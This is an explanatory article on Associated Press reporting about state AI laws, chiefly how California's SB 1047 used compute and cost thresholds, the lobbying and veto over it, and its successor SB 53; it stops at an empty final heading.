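# Matt O'Brien's Associated Press reporting on state AI laws, including California's SB 1047

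## What O'Brien reported and what other AP reporters wrote

Matt O'Brien is a technology writer for the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency. He works from Providence, Rhode Island, and covers the companies that build artificial intelligence, the people who use it or object to it, and the officials who try to regulate it. Since 2024, many of those officials have been state legislators. Congress has stalled on general AI legislation while states have gone ahead with their own, and the White House and some members of Congress have tried to limit what states can do.

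O'Brien wrote some of the AP's coverage of state AI laws. In September 2024 he explained the criteria for which models would have been covered by SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. In 2025 he and his colleague Matt Brown reported on a proposal in Congress to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Other AP reporters wrote much of the rest, including the agency's main stories on Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems. Many readers see these stories on other outlets' sites, where the credits are sometimes incomplete or wrong, so identifying O'Brien's stories takes some checking.

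State law is a small part of O'Brien's reporting. Quartz gives his title as "AP Technology Writer", and the stories that Fortune lists under his name from November 2025 onward are mostly about AI companies and the federal government. They cover the AI developer Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the testimony of Sam Altman, who heads ChatGPT maker OpenAI, in a trial over his dealings with Elon Musk. In May and June 2026, Fortune also ran his reports on an AI order that President Trump called off and another that Trump signed weeks later. Several other stories are about robots.

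O'Brien was writing about AI rules well before SB 1047. Insurance Journal carried his November 2021 story on New York City's plan to regulate AI hiring tools. Another of his stories, carried by Colorado Politics, involves state officials but not a state law. It reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware warned OpenAI of "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teens.

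### Two kinds of state law

Most of the bills that matter in AP's coverage are of two kinds. One kind, which includes SB 1047, addresses catastrophic risk from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These bills require developers to take steps to prevent rare and very large harms, such as an attack on a power grid or help with building a weapon. The duties apply to models whose training used more than a set number of calculations, known as a compute threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed a narrower successor, SB 53, a year later. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier-model laws as well, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

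The Colorado AI Act, by contrast, addresses unfair treatment by systems already in use. A law like this covers a system because of the decisions it helps to make, such as who gets a job, a home loan or medical care. *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes* (Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues, 2024) gave two examples of the harm that lawmakers had in mind: an AI that failed to assess Black medical patients accurately, and another that downgraded women's resumes. A program that sorts resumes may need very little computing power, so SB 1047 would not have covered it. Colorado's law would not cover even a very large frontier model if nobody used it for decisions about people.

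The proposed ten-year ban would have applied to both kinds. In *Trump’s ‘big, beautiful’ bill could block states from regulating AI*, Brown and O'Brien (2025) quoted the clause, which covered "artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems."

Many state laws fit neither description. By May 2025, half the states had laws on AI deepfakes in political campaigns, according to a tracker from the watchdog group Public Citizen that Brown and O'Brien cited. Bedayn and colleagues counted over 400 AI-related bills in statehouses in 2024, most of them aimed at a single industry or one part of the technology. Two years later, Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that lawmakers were moving further in that direction, with narrower bills on how chatbots interact with children or how employers use AI. Connecticut, for example, now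 requires employers to tell workers and job applicants when they are interacting with an AI system, according to an AP story in Fortune (2026).

### How AP credits its stories and how outlets reprint them

As a wire service, AP sends the same story to many outlets. Each outlet chooses the headline, how much of the story to run and how much of the credit to print. AP also updates its stories as news develops, so a site that publishes early may keep a version that AP has since replaced.

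Outlets that ran these AP stories differ most in their headlines. KSL, a Utah site, ran O'Brien's story on the computing threshold as *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, with his name only at the foot of the page. PBS News dated the same story 4 September and began its headline with "Regulators turn to math". The Winnipeg Free Press ran Marc Levy's survey of state laws under a headline about "some states", while Fox 32 Chicago's headline put Illinois first.

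The copies also vary in length. AP's story on the SB 1047 veto runs to more than twenty paragraphs in most copies, but the television station KOB ran a single sentence repeating the headline (Associated Press, 2024). A radio company's site cut the July 2025 story on the Senate's vote against the ban to three sentences and credited only the Associated Press (2025), not a reporter.

Copies of the same story sometimes differ in ways that matter. In the trade publication Broadband Breakfast's copy of the Associated Press veto story, *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures* (2024), the bill targets systems "that require more than $100 million to build." ABC News's copy adds "a high level of computing power" to that sentence. Someone who read only the first copy would think SB 1047 had only a cost test, and would miss the computing-power threshold that O'Brien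 had spent a whole story explaining.

Other differences are slips. In the Daily Herald's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*, senators vote to strike the provision "for the legislation". The PBS copy, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025), has "from the legislation", which suggests that an editor caught the mistake between versions.

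In March 2026, Seung Min Kim and O'Brien reported in *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* that the White House wanted Congress to override state AI laws it considers too burdensome. The radio company Audacy's copy of the story still has the AP's internal label, "4th-ld-writethru", in its web address. In newsroom shorthand, "ld" stands for "lead", the opening of a story, and a "writethru" is a complete text that replaces the earlier ones. Readers elsewhere may therefore have seen any of several earlier versions.

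An AP story can carry a byline, which names its writers, and a contributor line at the end, which names reporters who helped but did not write it. Outlets often drop one or the other. Identifying both the writers and the contributors for Associated Press' *House Republicans include a 10-year ban on US states regulating AI* (2025) takes two copies of the story. One site's reprint credits it to "AP News" but lists the contributors as Ali Swenson, Jesse Bedayn, Jeffrey Collins and Trân Nguyễn. Fortune's copy names Brown and O'Brien as the writers but omits the four contributors.

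Fortune credits the April 2024 story about state bills against AI bias to Bedayn, Susan Haigh, Nguyễn and Becky Bohrer, but AP's note at the foot of the page identifies the last three as contributors. A name in Fortune's author list is therefore good evidence that a reporter worked on a story, but weaker evidence that the reporter wrote it. The same is true of Fortune's author lists for O'Brien's stories.

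### The main stories, 2024 to 2026

The veto story is the easiest to misattribute to O'Brien, because it came out less than four weeks after his own story on the same bill. He does not appear to have worked on it. Broadband Breakfast and The Independent both credit only Nguyễn, though The Independent's site dropped the accented letters and printed "Trn Nguyn". Those two copies and ABC News's have no contributor line.

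A year later, Broadband Breakfast printed a note that O'Brien contributed to Nguyễn's story on the signing of SB 53, Associated Press' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* (2025). The lack of such a note on the veto story is therefore stronger evidence than it would otherwise be that he didn't contribute to it, though an editor could still have cut the note.

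Bedayn wrote AP's May 2024 story on the Colorado AI Act. Jonathan J. Cooper wrote *Why President Trump signed an executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025), AP's explanatory story on the December 2025 order.

| Date | Subject | Byline | O'Brien's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2024 | State bills against AI discrimination | Jesse Bedayn | None; three other reporters contributed |
| May 2024 | Colorado AI Act | Jesse Bedayn | Not in the byline |
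| 4 September 2024 | The compute threshold in SB 1047 | Matt O'Brien | Writer |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom's veto of SB 1047 | Trân Nguyễn | None found |
| 16 May 2025 | House proposal for a ten-year ban on state AI rules | Matt Brown and Matt O'Brien | Co-writer |
| 1 July 2025 | Senate vote to remove the ban | Matt Brown and Matt O'Brien | Co-writer |
| 29 September 2025 | Signing of SB 53 | Trân Nguyễn | Contributor |
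| 12 December 2025 | Trump's executive order against state AI rules | Jonathan J. Cooper | Not in the byline |
| 20 March 2026 | White House request that Congress override state AI laws | Seung Min Kim and Matt O'Brien | Co-writer |
| 14 June 2026 | Survey of new state AI laws | Marc Levy | Not in the byline |

O'Brien's name is on five of these ten stories. The threshold story is the only one he wrote alone, and the only one of the ten mainly about a technical question. The three he co-wrote are about attempts by Congress or the White House to displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. He wrote none of the stories mainly about a bill's progress through a state legislature. Nguyễn in Sacramento, Bedayn in Denver and Levy, who filed his survey from Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, covered that subject.

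The reporters shared more work than the bylines suggest. Bedayn and Nguyễn both contributed to the May 2025 story on the ban, and O'Brien contributed to Nguyễn's SB 53 story. O'Brien's earlier story on computing thresholds had described them as "an imperfect starting point to distinguish today's highest-performing generative AI systems" from more powerful successors. The SB 53 story uses the same phrase and nearly the same list of California companies, so his contribution may have been the background on thresholds. If so, part of that story is his text under Nguyễn's byline.

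### Reporting and opinion

All ten are news reports, and the opinions in them belong to the people quoted. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the nonprofit research division of the AI company Cohere, called compute thresholds "shortsighted" in a paper that O'Brien quotes. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, called the proposed ban "truly gross." O'Brien takes no position on any bill in the threshold story or the two stories on the ban, and it would be wrong to infer one from his choice of whom to quote.

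The reporters make some assessments in their own voice. Brown and O'Brien wrote in May 2025 that the ban "would be a major boon to the AI industry". In July they listed the opponents whom Senator Ted Cruz blamed for its defeat and noted that he had left out the many Republican state officials who also opposed it. A supporter of the ban could accept both the prediction that the industry would gain and the correction to Cruz's account.

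Headlines are even weaker evidence of what a reporter thinks. In Fortune's headline on the May 2025 story, critics warn that a "one-size-fits-all" approach "will backfire". The first phrase comes from a statement by South Carolina's attorney general, but nobody in the story uses the word "backfire".

AP has a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI, one of the companies in these stories, that gives OpenAI access to part of AP's text archives. A disclosure of the agreement appears at the end of the veto story on ABC News and in The Independent, but not in Broadband Breakfast's copy.

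## How SB 1047 decided which AI models were dangerous enough to regulate

O'Brien's story of 4 September 2024 explained how California's legislators had decided which AI models SB 1047 would cover. They had just passed the bill, and Governor Newsom had until the end of the month to sign or veto it. The fullest copy of the story is *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* on ABC News. Researchers can test a model on puzzles or logical reasoning, O'Brien wrote, but they have no easy way of knowing whether it is capable enough to endanger humanity. The legislators therefore used the amount of calculation that went into training the model as a proxy.

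### The two tests in the bill

Training an AI model means adjusting the billions of numbers inside it, called parameters, as it processes data. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, which computer scientists count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, and the total used in training is the model's training compute. SB 1047 set its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

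The bill's text, as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, defines a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Under the formula in a California Assembly committee analysis, developers would have calculated that cost using the average market price of cloud computing, so a company could not have avoided regulation by owning cheap chips.

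The bill covered only models over both the computing and cost thresholds, so if computing became cheap enough, a model would need more than 10^26 operations to be covered. The two thresholds coincide at a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations. If computing cost half that, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill, and a developer would have to use more than 2×10^26 operations to be covered. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), describes the cost test as a later amendment that responded to critics who expected cheaper computing to push many models that were no longer at the frontier over the computing threshold.

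The bill set separate thresholds for fine-tuning, the further training that developers often do on existing models. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a covered model became a new covered model once someone fine-tuned it with at least 3×10^25 additional operations at a cost above $10 million. O'Brien reported that Wiener treated the metric as temporary. That was true of the operation counts, which a state agency could have revised after 2027, but the agency could not have changed the dollar amounts.

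O'Brien compared California's threshold with two others. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the federal government about models above the same 10^26 threshold. The European Union's AI Act set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, which already covered some systems in use. Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, had compared the two thresholds by training cost in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He wrote that very few American companies had probably spent $100 million on one training run, but many companies had spent more than $10 million, so the EU would probably end up regulating far more companies than it anticipated.

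The EU's threshold is also less final than California's. *Beyond FLOPs* (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, 2026) points out that a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and that the European Commission can classify models below it as posing systemic risk.

### Operations in total, not per second

Early copies of O'Brien's story give the wrong unit for the threshold. ABC News's copy puts it at 10^26 operations "per second", or 100 septillion "calculations each second", and repeats the mistake in a later paragraph on the EU's law. KSL's shortened copy has the same error. The later wording on the site of Tulane University's Murphy Institute drops "per second" and refers to 100 septillion "calculations to train AI systems on huge troves of data." The Associated Press copy on the site of KTVZ, an Oregon television station, also has the right unit.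 None of these pages carries a correction note from AP, though KSL's archived copy has a general notice that its information may be outdated.

The two units differ as a car's speed differs from the distance it has driven. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips together, each performing 10^15 operations a second. The group performs 10^19 operations a second, so it would reach 10^26 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, which is a plausible length for a large training run. Real chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so the run would take longer. To perform 10^26 operations every second, the developer would need 100 billion such chips, more than ten for every person alive. If the early wording had been right, SB 1047 would have covered no model that anyone could build.

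Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use Nvidia's A100 chip as an example. The A100, now an old model, can perform 3.12×10^14 operations a second, or about 1.9×10^20 in a week. Ten thousand A100s would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations.

SB 1047's model threshold of 10^26 operations is a total, but it is easy to mistake for a rate because "FLOPS" is a standard abbreviation for operations per second, while many writers use "FLOPs" as the plural of FLOP. The bill's text on ETO AGORA also includes a per-second figure, defining a "computing cluster" partly by its capacity to perform at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that speed could reach the 10^26 total in under twelve days. The legal blog Inside Global Tech and a paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan, which is otherwise careful about how to count compute, both gave the model threshold as a per-second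 figure.

One quotation in the story could add to the confusion. It comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill. He compared a model's work to multiplying numbers on a calculator "ten trillion times or a hundred trillion times." A large model does roughly that many calculations to produce a few words, but training at the threshold takes at least a trillion times more.

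### Why regulators count operations

The argument for the threshold has three premises: models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, more capable models are more dangerous, and regulators can know how much compute a model was trained with before anyone releases it.

Evidence that compute tracks capability comes mostly from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors shrink as its training compute grows. Heim and Koessler note that models' abilities tend to improve as these errors shrink. But Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that researchers have shown scaling laws to hold only for errors in predicting the next piece of text. Skill at writing computer code has grown fairly predictably with compute, but other abilities have grown much more erratically. A regulator can therefore expect a model trained with more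 compute to be better than earlier ones, but can't tell from compute alone whether it can help someone build a weapon.

Inferring a model's danger from its capability requires assumptions about how people will use it. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders, and people will rely more heavily on a more capable model, so its failures will do more harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and compute as a less direct one. It recommends that regulators not use compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler agree, and want compute to serve as a first filter for picking out models that deserve closer testing. SB 1047 was fairly close to that idea, since crossing its threshold triggered safety duties rather than a ban.

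The best reason for counting operations is that a developer can estimate the total before training begins, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Tests of dangerous abilities, by contrast, can't be run until a model exists. Even Hooker grants that the count has the advantage of not depending on which chips the developer uses.

Deciding which computing to count is harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing that generates artificial training data, or the work a developer repeats after a run fails partway through. Heim and Koessler think such details matter little, because the compute in the largest training runs roughly doubles every six months. Their reasoning is fair for judging when the industry as a whole will cross a threshold, but the details still matter for a company whose model falls just under 10^26 by one counting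 method and just over it by another. That company has every reason to choose the method that keeps its model under the threshold.

### The objections and the replies

O'Brien quoted Hooker as finding "no clear scientific support" for using such metrics as a proxy for risk. In the paper, which Hooker first posted on 8 July 2024, those words apply only to the choice of 10^26 and 10^25. No government had explained why it chose those numbers over larger or smaller ones. The paper also says there is "limited scientific support" for sorting models by compute alone, so O'Brien's version isn't unfair, but Hooker would keep compute as one measure among several.

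Much of the paper's evidence is about small models catching up with large ones. Over two years, the best daily scores on a public leaderboard for models with under 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to about 77%. Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. These comparisons are weaker evidence against a compute threshold than they seem, because they count parameters rather than operations, and a small model trained on a lot of data can use more compute than a larger one trained on little. The comparisons are better evidence that developers keep getting more ability out of the same compute, so a fixed threshold will miss more and more capable models.

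Hooker proposes that regulators rank each year's models on an index of several measures and look closely at the top 5 to 10 percent. This threshold would not go out of date as a fixed number does, but a developer could not be sure of its model's rank until it saw what everyone else had released that year. The proposal therefore gives up much of what makes compute attractive as a measure. In their reply to Hooker, Heim and Koessler accept that she raises relevant challenges but say her paper "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for.

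Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, told O'Brien that the metric had emerged in "good faith" but was already growing obsolete as developers did more with smaller models. Jernite also objected that the threshold ignored how many people use a product, so a widely used system could do a lot of harm without any scrutiny under the bill. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after the veto, answers that regulators can count users only after release, when it may be too late. That answer works for the disasters SB 1047 was about, but not for the everyday harms Jernite seems to have had in mind. Transformer concedes that regulators need other tools for those.

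Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, described the threshold on a podcast as a limit on "how much math you're allowed to do". He asked what would happen if a cure for cancer needed a model above that threshold. SB 1047 would have let developers train a model of any size if they met its safety duties, so the cancer example is an argument about how much those duties would cost. Horowitz made a more serious point when he argued that lawmakers were wrong to expect only a handful of big companies to make the most capable models.

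Wiener answered that the line protected smaller developers. "This is not about smaller AI models," he told a hearing (Fortune, 2024). In a letter to Horowitz's firm, he wrote that the 10^26 line excluded many models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm, and that developers had already tested the models then public for highly hazardous abilities. This is a good argument about the models of 2024, but a weaker one about a model trained in 2027 with better methods and the same compute, since nobody had tested that model.

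Aguirre accepted much of the criticism. He told O'Brien that the thresholds were not "capturing exactly what we want them to capture", but that this was a poor argument for governments to do nothing and hope for the best. This is a strong reply to people who want no regulation at all. But Hooker and Jernite were asking for a different test, and to answer them a supporter has to show that the different test would work. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) comes closer to doing so. It defends compute and cost thresholds as perhaps the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate models well, and it distinguishes light duties from heavy ones. A badly placed threshold does little damage if crossing it only means that a developer must register its model, but a rule that restricts how companies deploy their models needs much more careful justification.

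### Two hard cases

Distillation trains a small model, the "student", on the outputs of a larger one, the "teacher". Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that it can produce powerful abilities with a fraction of the operations. Suppose the teacher took 2×10^26 operations and $200 million to train, and the student took 10^24 operations. SB 1047 would have covered the teacher but not the student, even if the student had picked up most of the teacher's hazardous abilities. The bill's fine-tuning rule would not have covered the student either, because the student is a new model and not a retrained copy of the teacher.

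Lawmakers can partly close this gap. The EU's AI Act, in a passage Heim and Koessler quote, counts the compute used to generate artificial training data toward a model's total. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn write that the version of New York's RAISE Act signed in December 2025 explicitly covered distilled models, though legislators have since overhauled that law. The gap also matters less when one company makes both the teacher and the student model, because the teacher already brings that company under the law, but it is harder to regulate an outsider who trains a student on another company's outputs.

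The other hard case is a model that gains ability by computing for longer when it answers, which researchers call using more inference compute. OpenAI released the first well-known example, o1, in the same month as O'Brien's story. It generally does better the longer it works on a problem before replying. Its training compute stays the same however long it runs, so a threshold based on training compute doesn't account for the added ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a later small version, o3-mini, matched o1 in mathematics and coding and was probably trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

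Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. At the low end of that range, a model trained with 2×10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26, and at the high end 5×10^24 would be enough. However, the comparison is with a larger model that has had no such improvements, and developers improve their largest models too. The biggest models may well stay ahead while smaller ones pass the level of ability that first worried legislators.

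*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends counting inference compute as well as training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that this would be awkward because a model's legal status would depend on how each customer used it. The same paper also offers some reassurance, since an older model may not be able to make good use of 100,000 times more inference compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, as of September 2026, no compute-threshold regime imposed duties on inference. It still recommends training compute as a first screen.

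### Thresholds in law since 2024

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so O'Brien's statement that companies must report models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the federal government is out of date. Three states now use the same threshold.

| Law | Training compute | Money test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | Over 10^26 | None | Revoked January 2025 |
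| SB 1047 | Over 10^26 | Over $100 million in training cost | Vetoed September 2024 |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | None | Duties began August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as overhauled | Over 10^26 | Same as California's | Enacted |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Same as California's | Most provisions begin January 2027 |

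The state laws also count computing power used after the original training run. California's total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other major changes to the model, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Including reinforcement learning matters for models like o1, which depend heavily on it.

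Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists more than $100 million in compute costs as an additional requirement in New York, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the same laws without mentioning it. The version signed in December 2025 did include that requirement, so Skadden may be describing the older text.

When O'Brien wrote, no public model met California's threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that by April 2025 two models did, and about 30 exceeded the EU's. It forecasts between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* still put the count at "a handful". Even if the forecast is correct, it won't show whether Horowitz was right to expect more than a handful of companies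 at the frontier, because one company can train many models.

At least one important model also fell below the threshold. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship when it came out in August 2025, took about 6.6×10^25 operations to train, two-thirds of the threshold, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI cited in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026).

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead of individual models. Their sample rule covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI models. It would apply whether the company's ability came from training, inference or a method not yet invented, and regulators can track spending more easily than training techniques. The rule could miss a developer that builds something dangerous cheaply, for example by distilling another company's model. The new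 state laws partly adopt this approach with their revenue test, but a company with billions in revenue still has no duties under them unless it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to assess the definition of a frontier model, including its compute threshold, by 1 January 2027. Heim and Koessler give reasons to move a threshold in either direction. It could be lowered because developers can now get the same ability from less compute. It could be raised if models just above it turn out to be harmless and cheaper computing brings in developers who can't easily afford to comply.

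## The lobbying over SB 1047, Newsom's veto and the laws that followed

SB 1047 would have imposed duties on developers of models that crossed its thresholds before training, before release and every year afterward. The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August 2024 and the Senate passed it 30–9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The Senate's majority was large enough, but the Assembly's was six votes short. FastDemocracy's page tracking the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists no override vote.

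### What the bill required

Most of the duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) were meant to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Harm on the same scale also counted if a model acting with little human oversight caused it by doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition included other harms of comparable severity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill didn't say how many deaths counted as "mass casualties".

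Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for the risk of critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request.

Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The developer could not release the model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained.

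SB 1047 would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026. They would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of them. Employees could have taken concerns to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner without retaliation, even if their company had broken no law. The same protection would have covered contractors, and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

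The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty was up to 10 percent of the market cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages.

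The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) says developers could be liable "if AI models they directly control were to cause harm". That is a little too broad, because the bill penalized violations. A developer that had taken reasonable care and met its other duties would have had a defense under the bill even after a disaster.

### Who lobbied and what they argued

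Nguyễn's veto story for the Associated Press listed startups, tech giants and several Democratic members of the US House among the bill's opponents. Many tech companies had spent the year lobbying alongside the California Chamber of Commerce against AI regulation generally. Two other bills they opposed, one on labeling AI-generated content and one on discrimination by AI hiring tools, had failed in August. Critics of SB 1047, including the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, said it would "kill California tech" and discourage developers from building large models or sharing open-source software. O'Brien's threshold story had already presented the investors' view through Ben Horowitz.

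Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that eight California members of Congress wrote to Newsom calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", and that OpenAI's leaders also opposed it.

The open-source objection had some basis in the bill's text. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm from copies that others had altered, which is hard when anyone can modify the model. The shutdown duty, however, applied only to copies the developer controlled, so a company that published its model would not have had to switch off other people's copies. The startups' objection was less direct, because few could spend $100 million on a training run. Their best argument was that the bill might make large developers less willing to share models that startups build on.

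The Associated Press named Elon Musk and Anthropic as supporters of the bill. Supporters told AP that it would bring some transparency to an industry whose developers don't fully understand how their models behave. They also said its requirements resembled safeguards that leading companies had already promised the White House. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI over its attitude to risk, called large models "a crazy amount of power to have any private company control unaccountably". O'Brien had quoted another supporter, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Gizmodo's *California Governor Vetoes AI Bill Aimed at Preventing Catastrophic Harms* lists celebrities and the workers who build AI among those who lobbied.

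AI companies were therefore split, and Anthropic's support makes it hard to argue that no leading developer could have lived with the bill.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". But he objected to how the bill chose what to regulate.

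Newsom argued that because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. This is a reason to cover more models. The fixed $100 million cost test would have excluded a cheap, dangerous model, but an amendment could have changed that. The same worry applies to any law that covers only part of a problem, and Newsom offered no evidence that this one would have misled people.

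Newsom also wrote that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. No small amendment could have met this objection, because the whole bill regulated models rather than their uses. But where a company deploys a model matters much less for the harms SB 1047 addressed than for those in hiring or lending, since someone who wants help with a weapon can ask an ordinary chatbot. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that if developers may build unsafe systems, rules about how people use them come too late, because nobody can enforce those rules on users. The bill's duties also fell mainly on developers, so a business that used a large model to summarize its email would have had none.

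Newsom's best reason for a veto was that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. A California governor cannot amend a bill, and no amendment could have supplied that analysis by the end of September. But he could have signed the bill and asked the legislature to revise it in 2025, since the audits and the largest penalties would not have started until January 2026.

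A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers models based on training compute, regardless of where companies deploy them. If those features were enough to justify the veto, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. The bills differ more in how much they require of developers, so the burden on companies probably mattered more to him than he indicated in his veto message. In September 2024, before the veto, he told a software conference that SB 1047 could have "a chilling effect on the industry", the Associated Press reported.

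Wiener responded to the veto by saying that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". In a post quoted by Legal Dive, he said AI companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". He was largely right, since California had no frontier-model law in force for another fifteen months. But in this reply he argued for having some law, without answering Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 covered the wrong things.

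### SB 53

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state develop guardrails for powerful models. The group included the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections as near-term priorities, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

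Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*: rules written too early may entrench bad policies, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. The report's answer was to let companies design their own safety practices, make them disclose the evidence, and give the government power to check it. Wiener wrote SB 53 along these lines. A California Legislature analysis lists the advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's sponsors.

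The Associated Press story on the signing, to which O'Brien contributed, said the law requires companies to publish safety protocols for their most advanced models and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Some tech companies opposed it and wanted federal rules instead, while Anthropic called its requirements "practical safeguards". The story imprecisely describes covered systems as ones that "run on a huge amount of computing power", but the legal test is how much computing was used to train them.

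AP also reported that the law protects whistleblowers but did not mention any limits on who qualifies. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) found that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Winshell's earlier story, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025), reported that industry lobbying had weakened the bill as a whole.

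| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it targets | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage, among others | More than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Safety plan | Required, with a redacted copy published | Required and published |
| Release of a risky model | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | No ban |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
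| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Penalty | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then up to 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
| AI companies | Anthropic for, OpenAI against | Anthropic for, OpenAI lobbied against |

For a company above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue, whereas SB 1047's penalties would have grown with the cost of the model.

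The American Enterprise Institute defends the lighter approach, arguing that mandated transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument depends on the state receiving the information, which went badly in the first big test of SB 53.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

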